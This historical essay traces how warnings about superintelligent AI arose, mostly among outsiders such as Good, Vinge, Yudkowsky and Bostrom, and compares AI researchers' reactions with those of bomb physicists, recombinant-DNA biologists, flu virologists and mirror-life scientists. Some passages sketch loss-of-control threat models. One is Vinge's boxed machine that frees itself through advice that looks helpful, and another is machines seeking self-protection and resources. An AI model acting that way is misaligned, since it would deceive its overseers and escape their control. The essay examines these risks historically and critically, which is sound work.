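The people who later took up the warning mostly started from a paper by I. J. Good, Michie's friend from Bletchley Park. Good was a statistician with a doctorate in mathematics from Cambridge, and when he wrote the paper he held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. He was close to AI research, though he did not run an AI project. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network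 that learned to recognise simple patterns, and it persuaded him that such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On this account, its makers would have to learn from the machine how to control it. Good found it curious that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction" (passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good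 1964*).

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so he was not trying to stop the work. He had been just as hopeful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. He expected the machines to cure so much disease that they caused overpopulation, and to put so many people out of work that they would have to suggest political remedies for the problems they had created. To prevent rival machines from coming into conflict, he wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia built the first two, he supposed that the machines would meet at a summit and decide to join together. He also wrote that the old line about a computer doing only what its programmers tell it had "begun to wear thin", two years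 after Samuel had used a version of it against Wiener.

Good eventually reversed his opening sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat learned of it from Good's assistant. Good was eighty-two and had little to lose by saying this, which fits the idea that having a stake in a field discourages people from warning about it. But he gave international competition as his reason, and attributed his earlier hope to the Cold War.

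### Novelists, mailing lists and a new institute

Vernor Vinge taught in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own work, describes a 1983 column in Omni magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He used the term for the point at which machines cleverer than people make the future unpredictable. He gave the full argument at a 1993 symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030.

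Vinge thought Good had understood the intelligence explosion but not its "most disturbing consequences". Such a machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining it and examining its results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, with captors who think a million times more slowly. In a year, the captors would do about thirty-two seconds' worth of thinking, and over several years the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to set him free. Vinge thought that building strict rules into the machine's mind would fail too, because the rules would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Laws against building the machine, he argued, would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

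He did not ask for a ban, and he said explicitly that he did not want less money for AI research. He thought the human race might die out, but also that people might become immortal by merging with their machines. He came to the subject through fiction, where writers who tried to imagine the future in technical detail found that they could no longer do so past a certain date. He could have reached the subject this way even if AI researchers had been willing to discuss it.

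In the 1990s people who shared Vinge's interest met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and, later, SL4, where they discussed transhumanism and the Singularity. Muehlhauser attributes 18 of the 65 forecasts in his collection to this tight-knit group. One of its members co-founded the institute whose contractors gathered the forecasts, and Muehlhauser later directed that institute, so the collection probably overstates the group's share of the debate.

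Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had left school after eighth grade and had no degree, set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, provided the early money, and the investor Peter Thiel later became an important donor. Yudkowsky originally planned to build a superhuman machine as soon as possible, because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be good. This made him an insider in 2000, although no university department would have recognised him as a colleague. Within a few years he decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to the problem of how to make such a machine friendly.

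Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. His 2002 paper on existential risks, published in a journal connected with the association, listed a badly programmed superintelligence alongside nuclear war, engineered disease and asteroid impacts. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He became director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

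Bostrom came to AI through a general interest in human extinction, and would have included it in his list of risks whatever AI researchers were saying. Like Vinge and Yudkowsky, he also hoped for great benefits from the technology, whereas climatologists had no such hopes for coal. Transhumanists who warned about superintelligence were warning about the thing they most wanted, and in that respect were more like AI researchers than the word "outsider" suggests.

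### Computer scientists who raised the danger

Computer scientists had not gone silent. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list discussions of the subject by Minsky in 1984 and by Ray Solomonoff, another participant in the Dartmouth meeting, in 1985. These are some of the insiders who wrote about powerful machines before the panels and polls of the following years:

| Year | Who | Position | What they wrote |
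|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Marvin Minsky | MIT | In an afterword to a story by Vinge, that a program free to choose its own methods may fulfil our wishes in ways we never intended |
| 1985 | Ray Solomonoff | Independent researcher | How fast machines might improve after reaching human level, and the social effects |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Carnegie Mellon University | That robots would surpass people and become their heirs, which he welcomed |
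| 1994 | Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni | University of Washington | That colleagues should find ways to stop software agents from harming people |
| 1995 | Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig | Berkeley; software industry | A textbook section asking what happens if AI succeeds |
| 2000 | Bill Joy | Chief scientist, Sun Microsystems | That people should give up some research into robotics, genetics and nanotechnology |
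| 2005 | Hugo de Garis | Utah State University | That a dispute over building superhuman machines would lead to a world war |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro | Former professor, University of Illinois | That almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to protect itself and acquire resources |

Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous programs unless researchers had a credible way of making them safe. Their stake in the field therefore gave them a reason to raise the problem, much as carmakers have a commercial reason to recall unsafe cars. The conflict-of-interest explanation leaves out this possibility.

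Russell and Norvig's book became the standard AI textbook, and more than a thousand universities have used it. From the second edition on, its list of possible dangers included the possibility that the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. The book's wide use suggests that AI researchers were not trying to keep the subject from their students, although a lecturer short of time could easily leave out the last chapters.

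Joy designed software and computer systems rather than thinking machines. He became alarmed in 1998 after a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to the Singularity, and he worried in print that his own work might help to build the technology that replaced people. De Garis had spent years trying to build an artificial brain. He held the most frightening opinion of anyone in the table, that the war would kill billions, but he went on with the work because he found the prospect of godlike machines magnificent. Neither man was protecting himself from an unwelcome belief.

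AI researchers therefore gave the warning themselves but left most of the sustained work on it to outsiders. Minsky wrote an afterword, Russell and Norvig a few pages, and Joy a magazine article. Yudkowsky and Bostrom worked mainly on the danger, found donors, hired people, and answered objections year after year. None of the university researchers in the table led a group devoted to it until 2016, when Russell opened a centre at Berkeley, also made possible by outside money, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

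### The AAAI panel, 2008–2009

The field's main professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), took up the subject in 2008. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, appointed a panel, which AAAI charged with considering the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five members, including Etzioni, Waltz, Margaret Boden and Andrew Ng, then a young professor at Stanford, but not Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Russell.

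The panel's interim report (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*) reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that dealt with the question suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes", sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort ...", and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

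The rationale is hard to find. Horvitz and Selman describe AI as a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", whose scientists find the pace somewhat disappointing. They contrast this with the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to deal with a sudden new ability to alter genes. In 2009 this was a fair reason to think the danger was distant, but it does not show that people could control a highly capable machine once somebody built it, which was the question Wiener and Good had raised. The chairs attribute the concerns to "lay people", science fiction and futurists, although Good had helped to run one of the first electronic computers and Minsky had helped to found the field.

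Some panelists also wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and establish how likely it was, even though the group was ready to tell the public that the likelihood was low. The members agreed that research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. They also foresaw malicious software that would study its victims and act on what it learned, though they did not yet know of any examples.

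The word "overall" also covered a wide range of opinion. David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control, thought it certain that machines would one day improve themselves beyond human intelligence, perhaps within a couple of decades, and has called this an incredibly dangerous scenario. The society trusted him enough to give him that role, but the published summary left out his view. Some years after the panel, he wrote that most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in AI.

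Five years later Horvitz's co-chair, Selman, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that members had generally felt the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings "came from outside AI", and members thought them too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds. His main explanation was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years, so planning and reasoning programs could use what cameras and microphones picked up. He also listed commercial interests "at a scale never seen before in our field".

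### Stanford's hundred-year study

Horvitz wanted the panel's discussions to continue, and in 2014 Stanford University agreed to host a programme that would report every five years for a century. In its founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), he included loss of control among eighteen topics and asked whether such outcomes were possible and what could prevent them. But he predicted that delays in applying AI, which he blamed for unnecessary deaths in hospitals, would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns some people had voiced. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". Under the heading of communication, he asked how anxiety about losing control might lead to "a slow down or shutdown of important AI research".

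That last question is the clearest sign in these documents that a leader of the field saw the warning as a threat to the work. It does not show that this made him judge the warning unfairly, and his proposal to study the danger for a hundred years suggests he did not want the subject closed.

The programme's first full report came out in September 2016. Its panel, chaired by Peter Stone, who had served on the AAAI panel, found no reason to fear that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel had chosen to study life in a typical North American city in 2030, so it could hardly have counted a later danger as imminent. It also said superhuman robots were probably impossible, the claim that made Russell suspect tribalism.

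Russell complained mainly about the quality of his colleagues' arguments. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell describes how technical audiences respond when he explains the problem. Some deny that it can be real, for reasons he said "might charitably be described as wishful thinking" and for others he thought more substantial. Some accept it but say that nobody can solve it, or that it is best not to mention it. Others offer an instant solution. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that the field was working on a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. The reply works because Ng had treated advanced AI as remote while laboratories were spending money to build it.

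### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had become the best-known voice of reassurance. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Samuel had made much the same argument when he said that machines have no will. This argument addresses the story of a computer that wakes up and turns against its makers, but not Wiener's fear of a machine that pursues the purpose its owner gave it.

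In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked AAAI fellows when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, and 80 replied, 41% of those he asked. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted the last two groups together, 92.5% of respondents, as putting superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

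Russell was one of the 67.5%. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about a threat to humanity, but that Bostrom had, in a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically for people. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

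They objected mainly to the inference from "not soon" to "not a threat". By that logic, they wrote, we should also ignore climate change and castigate the people who bring it up. Two advocates of research on the danger had made a similar comparison in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). Both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to, but thought that preparing for them would take several decades, as managing climate change does. If preparation takes thirty years and the machines are twenty-five years away, people are already five years late. Etzioni's poll could show only that the fellows thought the machines were far off, and nobody had measured how long preparation would take.

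Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll, but Bostrom's figures were not strong either. Only twenty-nine of the hundred researchers replied, and people who take the subject seriously may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Etzioni's question was also reasonable for a research funder deciding what to pay for first.

In a brief published answer, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that scientists should assess statements about the risk "based on data", said that his article had offered unique data, and concluded that "time will tell". He did not respond to the point that his data were about dates rather than the risk itself. People may get only one chance to avoid such a danger, so waiting for time to tell amounts to deciding not to prepare.

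### Three accounts of the handover

None of the people in the table appears to have lost a post, grant or publication for warning, and two of them wrote the book their successors learned from. This counts against one explanation, that insiders drove the subject out, since we would then expect to find such losses before the outsiders arrived. The open hostility came later. Yampolskiy has collected a long list of insults, from "alarmism" to "Terminator-like fantasies", and many were responses to books and interviews of the 2010s, when Bostrom and Yudkowsky were already well known. However, milder pressure could have gone unnoticed, because a student who quietly picked a safer thesis topic would leave no trace in the record.

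Another account is that outsiders came to the subject through their own interests, which best explains why these particular people took it up. Vinge came from science fiction, Bostrom from the study of extinction, and Yudkowsky from a plan to build the machine. Nobody in AI had turned down a warning and passed it on to them. The money followed their interest, and the institute Atkins paid for was at first meant to hasten superintelligence. After its purpose changed, though, its staff had a financial interest in finding danger, since donors who fear catastrophe are unlikely to keep paying people who conclude that there is none. Their later warnings should be discounted somewhat for that reason, as should AI researchers' reassurances.

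*Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) reprinted the panel's findings in a book. A commentary printed with it described talk about the Singularity as "very different from concerns such as climate change", because it was only partly about avoiding disaster. The commentary predicted that people would join in "mostly for happy reasons", so nobody needed to issue warnings that others ignored. Hope did bring transhumanists to the subject before fear did. The commentary also expected more people to join over time, but by 2009 the leading researchers had looked at the subject and mostly felt comfortable.

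The last explanation is that transhumanism made the warning disreputable, which kept other insiders away. The panel's remarks about novels and futurists support it, as does Selman's recollection that the warnings seemed over-hyped. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the Singularity very seriously since 2006, and apologised for "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the field should take the issue very seriously. This gap between private and public opinion suggests that they kept quiet about their concern, rather than talking themselves out of it through motivated reasoning.

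Transhumanism can only partly explain why AI researchers found human-level machines an awkward topic, because the awkwardness came first. Good complained in 1965 that only science fiction discussed the subject, and McDermott worried about crackpottery in 1976, long before the transhumanist mailing lists. The researchers' own failed forecasts had made the topic awkward, which left it to people with no scientific reputation to lose. Their involvement then made it more awkward.

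The change Selman described helps test whether a conflict of interest shaped researchers' opinions. Between 2009 and 2014 technology companies began to spend heavily on AI, so researchers had far more to lose if the public became afraid of it. If that stake had determined their opinions, concern should have fallen, but Selman saw it rise and attributed this mainly to machines' new abilities. Concern may also have grown because it became more respectable. Bostrom's Oxford post, Russell's support and public statements by the physicist Stephen Hawking came in the same few years, and their effect can't be separated from that of better machines using the existing record.

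Individual cases point in both directions. Ng, who made the remark about Mars, was running research at the Chinese search company Baidu. Shane Legg had even more at stake as a co-founder of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. He had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and expected the risks to matter in practice once human-level AI arrived, perhaps in the 2020s. He and his co-founders made it a condition of the sale that Google set up an ethics board for AI.

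## Scientists who warned about their own work: physics and biology

Shane Legg was building a technology whose risks worried him, and scientists in other fields had been in that position before. Physicists who made the atomic bomb argued against dropping it on a city without warning. Molecular biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, and in 2024 a group of biologists called for a ban on a kind of bacterium that several of them had hoped to create. But virologists mostly defended experiments that made dangerous viruses more contagious. These cases can show whether having a stake in the work always makes scientists defensive, but not how often it does, because historians are more likely to record insiders' warnings than their silence.

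### The physicists who built the bomb

Leo Szilard helped start the American bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. By 1945 he was working at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, a branch of the Manhattan Project. As Germany's defeat drew near, the Chicago scientists turned their attention from military need to the ethics of using the bomb, according to Smith's *Case study* (1976). On 2 June the physicist Arthur Compton told them the conclusions of the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb. The briefing set off a flurry of activity, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and nine days later a committee of seven under the Nobel laureate James Franck finished a secret report.

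In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that America could not keep its lead in nuclear weapons for long, because British, French and Russian physicists knew the basic science and Russia probably had uranium. A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities either, since an enemy afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. In their view, only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that an agreement needed. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If there was no hope of an agreement, they thought it better to delay even a demonstration, because the arms race would begin the next morning. They expected other countries to take three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years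 later.

The Franck committee anticipated the objection that scientists who had started the atomic bomb project were now reluctant to see the bomb used. It answered that the scientists had hurried only because they feared a German bomb. A military censor inked out the next sentence.

Speaking up carried a personal risk. The report was secret under the Espionage Act, so the committee could not take its case to the newspapers. Szilard then organised *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 colleagues signed. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the Allies had made their surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was already looking for something to use against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents his letter of 4 July to Winston Churchill's science adviser, asking about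 a meeting with Szilard.

The scientists risked less as physicists because they did not ask anyone to stop nuclear research. They wanted international controls to leave as much freedom for peaceful work as safety allowed, and they suggested that the bomb factories could later produce power and radioactive materials. They had also finished most of their own work on the bomb by then. They were criticising the government's plans for their work, so they were closer to climatologists criticising the use of coal than to AI researchers doubting the goal of AI.

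The scientists' warnings did not prevent the use of the bomb, and other equally expert insiders disagreed with them. Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence made up the Interim Committee's scientific panel. Their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but also recognised an "obligation to our nation to use the weapons". On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed that it saw no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. Neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw the *Szilard Petition* before Hiroshima, according to the petition's introduction on a museum website.

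Few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should carry on after Germany was beaten. Joseph Rotblat, who left the project, was an exception. Richard Feynman said much later that in the rush to assemble the bombs he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Secrecy may explain some of the silence, because many workers on the project did not know what they were making. But Feynman knew, and he described putting the question off rather than protecting his career.

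### Berg's letter and Asilomar

Molecular biologists went further than the Chicago physicists by asking one another to stop. In the early 1970s Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, objected, and Berg gave up the plan. Then Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple way of splicing foreign DNA into plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Other laboratories asked for the plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked that some of them were planning the kind of experiment he had given up two years earlier.

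Berg gathered a committee at MIT in April 1974, and Science and Nature published its letter in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One kind used animal tumour viruses, and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. All eleven signers were experts, and some had made the dangerous experiments possible. The letter cites published or unpublished work by Cohen, Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis, who all signed.

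They risked losing time, and possibly priority, to any rival who ignored the letter. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, so nobody gained an advantage by continuing. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Berg later pointed out that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, which was no longer so once many biologists worked for companies.

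In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and resume most of the other work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. These included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into rules. The organisers kept biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda, so in effect the scientists treated the danger as a matter of laboratory safety, which they knew how to deal with.

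The Scientist called the meeting "contentious and grueling", although most people came to regard it as a success. Some of the biologists who had raised the alarm changed their minds, including James Watson, who came to regret signing the 1974 letter and said there was no evidence that the work was dangerous. By then the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had temporarily stopped some of the research at Harvard, and Congress was considering laws to regulate it. The experiments did prove far safer than the committee had feared. But Watson also directed a laboratory that wanted to do them, so he had an interest in the conclusion that the evidence supported. A precaution can also be sensible even if the harm never comes.

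### Virologists on both sides

In 2011 the laboratories of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets. A board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended that the journals omit key details of the work in case somebody misused them. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced in *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) that they would stop such work for 60 days.

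The motives for this pause differed from those for Berg's. Berg's committee acted because its members were worried, whereas the flu researchers assured the public that their experiments had been safe and wanted time to explain the benefits. Fouchier acknowledged their concern that a government might step in and said it was "a pity that it has come to this", according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012) by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that laboratories with their governments' approval should resume the work, and the researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013.

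The dispute returned in 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories. On 14 July the Cambridge Working Group (2014), which included the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, asked scientists to curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Two weeks later a group called Scientists for Science replied that researchers could work safely with dangerous pathogens, and that existing regulations and well-run laboratories offered better protection than limits on the types of experiment.

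Both groups published their founders' names and employers but not their professions. The table sorts the founders by the work each is best known for.

| Main work | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses, or the body's response to them | 1 | 33 |
| Other laboratory or clinical science | 5 | 4 |
| Epidemiology | 6 | 0 |
| Biosecurity, law, ethics or advocacy | 6 | 0 |

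A few people could fit in a neighbouring row, but the pattern would hold. The Cambridge group's only virus researcher was Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, who studied tumour-causing viruses. Seven founders of Scientists for Science, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had also signed the 2012 pause, while none of the eighteen people in the Cambridge group had.

Scientists' positions match their professions very closely here, as the conflict-of-interest explanation predicts. But most of the founders of Scientists for Science did not do the disputed experiments. They worked on polio, hepatitis C, measles or herpes, and a ban on making bird flu more contagious would not have harmed them directly. Edelmann, Moody and Light (2017), in *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research*, found the same in the larger group that signed one of the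 two statements. They matched 378 signers with 19,257 of their publications and identified each signer's co-authors and specialism.

Specialists in virology and immunology tended to support the research, even after Edelmann and colleagues controlled for the positions of the specialists' co-authors. Specialists in public health and evolutionary genetics tended to oppose it, but their specialities predicted little after the same adjustment. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that supporters relied on their familiarity with laboratory safety, while opponents drew more on colleagues who shared a general worry about epidemics. They note that the vast majority of signers had no simple financial interest, and that the data cannot prove that colleagues influenced one another.

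Familiarity is a fair explanation, but it is hard to separate from having a stake in the work. People who spend years in a virology laboratory learn how safe the procedures are, but they also build a career there. A virologist could reasonably fear that limits on one kind of experiment would spread to others. The Obama administration announced a moratorium in October 2014, and two months later Ralph Baric, a coronavirus specialist, was complaining that it had stopped his work even though, he said, he was doing nothing worrisome (Greenfieldboyce, 2014, for National Public Radio). Virologists were also concerned about their field's reputation. The founders of Scientists for Science wrote that they were united in seeing that "the reputation of science in general, and microbiology in particular, is defended". Paul Duprex, one of the organisers, told CIDRAP in *Scientists voice support for research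 on dangerous pathogens* that some people could make things worse by "scare-mongering". Bostrom had described a risk that AI developers would close ranks in the same way.

Scientists for Science also held the two sides of the question to different standards. The founders said they were confident that the research was safe, but that its risks and benefits were hard to assess accurately because the benefits often came later and by surprise. They could fairly claim to know how well their laboratories ran, but that is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic. Ten such laboratories would have about a 90% chance of running for ten years without causing one (0.999 to the power of 100). Duprex's slides for a later meeting on the subject include the reassurance that "the end of the world has not arrived", which would probably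 be true even if the risk were unacceptable.

The Cambridge group had its own interests, since governments would hire epidemiologists and biosecurity specialists to assess the risks, and these specialists would lose nothing if the experiments stopped. Some virologists openly opposed colleagues. In *An Avian H7N1 Gain-of-Function Experiment of Great Concern* (Wain-Hobson, 2014), Simon Wain-Hobson of the Institut Pasteur in Paris disputed three distinguished virologists' defence of an experiment that made another bird flu spread through the air. The infectious disease researcher Ian Lipkin belonged to both camps. He had signed a letter asking the European Commission to evaluate the risks and benefits of such research, according to Scientific American's *A Call for Urgent Talks on Mutant Flu-Strain Research*, and he later signed the Scientists for Science statement. David Relman, a Stanford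 microbiologist in the Cambridge group, thought the two sides were not very far apart.

Politicians eventually decided the matter. The government lifted its moratorium in 2017, but the dispute over the origin of covid-19 revived the debate, and in May 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) put the ban into effect. Researchers must judge in writing whether their proposals fall under it, and they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report dangerous work. Reviewers at their institutions must have no conflict of interest with the research, and an independent body examines doubtful cases. The ban applies only to federal money, but institutions that receive it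 must also report each year any such research they do with other funds.

### Mirror-image bacteria

The biologists who warned about mirror bacteria had been enthusiastic about making them five years earlier. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and living things use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. A group of biologists chose to work on making one at a workshop in 2019, and *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* quotes John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute as saying that "everybody" thought it was cool. The work could reveal how life began and help to produce drugs that the body does not break down. The US National Science Foundation gave Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and three colleagues a grant of $3 million,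 according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

Biosecurity experts then asked the researchers what would happen if a mirror cell escaped or infected somebody. They had not considered it, Adamala says in an article reposted on Slashdot as *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. As with Berg and Pollack, somebody outside the project raised the question, but the researchers took it seriously. Dozens of specialists spent months on it. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might grow unchecked in people, animals, plants and soil.

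In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in Science, with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and they called for a ban on research aimed at creating them, as Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times. The 38 included Adamala, Glass and Michael Kay, a biochemist who had also hoped to help create mirror life. Relman and Thomas Inglesby, who had founded the Cambridge Working Group with Lipsitch ten years before, were also among them.

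The scientists who had worked towards mirror cells before warning against them gave up a long-term ambition and a possible source of grants. They lost less than virologists would have lost from a ban, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium yet. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports the scientists' estimate that this capability was at least a decade away. They could also continue working on mirror-image molecules that don't reproduce, which are promising as medicines. It is unknown whether they would have been as willing to give up an organism that was already growing in their laboratories.

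The danger is still somewhat uncertain. Nobody has ever observed a mirror organism, and British scientific advisers have noted that its structure might also make it worse at infecting normal cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

Institutions have responded unusually quickly. Several American funders have said they will not pay for research aimed at mirror life, and the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research. In the same month the research organisation RAND published *Mirror Life* (2026), a strategy for preventing anyone from creating it. RAND's researchers are less confident that scientists will hold back. Some laboratories have named a mirror cell as a goal, and some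 scientists may pursue it because they reject the concerns or think they can control the risk, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*.

### When insiders warned, and whether AI was like that

Insiders gave their clearest warnings when they could name what should not happen. Franck's committee warned about a bomb that would be ready within weeks, and Berg's about two kinds of experiment that other laboratories were already planning. Mirror bacteria were a decade or more away, but biologists could already describe the organism and explain why the usual defences would fail.

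Before 2015 nobody in AI could have drawn up a list like Berg's. Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, which did not tell researchers which programs not to write. Almost none of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll expected human-level machines within twenty years. Weizenbaum did name a project that researchers should refuse, the Pentagon's work on speech recognition, but not because he feared that machines would escape human control.

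The community also had to be able to pause its work. Berg's letter worked because his colleagues were few enough to reach and all of them complied, whereas the Chicago physicists could not stop a bomb that belonged to the army. AI was well placed to pause in the early 1970s, when a few laboratories did most of the American work, one Pentagon agency paid for most of it, and the group at Villa Serbelloni brought together researchers from three countries. The researchers still did nothing, so a small community is not enough. By 2014 AI had become a worldwide industry in which companies competed for researchers and customers, and a laboratory that paused alone would mostly have helped its rivals.

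Scientists could stop more easily when they had other work to turn to. Berg's pause left most of molecular biology open, and the physicists could go back to their universities. Fouchier and Kawaoka had fewer alternatives, since how bird flu becomes contagious was the question they were studying, and by October 2012 they were arguing that their own pause should end. AI researchers were somewhere in between. They could work on medical diagnosis or machine vision without aiming at general intelligence, and in the 1980s many did, though for reasons unrelated to danger. But general intelligence was the field's founding goal, and a better learning method for recognising pictures might also bring it closer, so the dangerous part of AI was hard to separate and give up.

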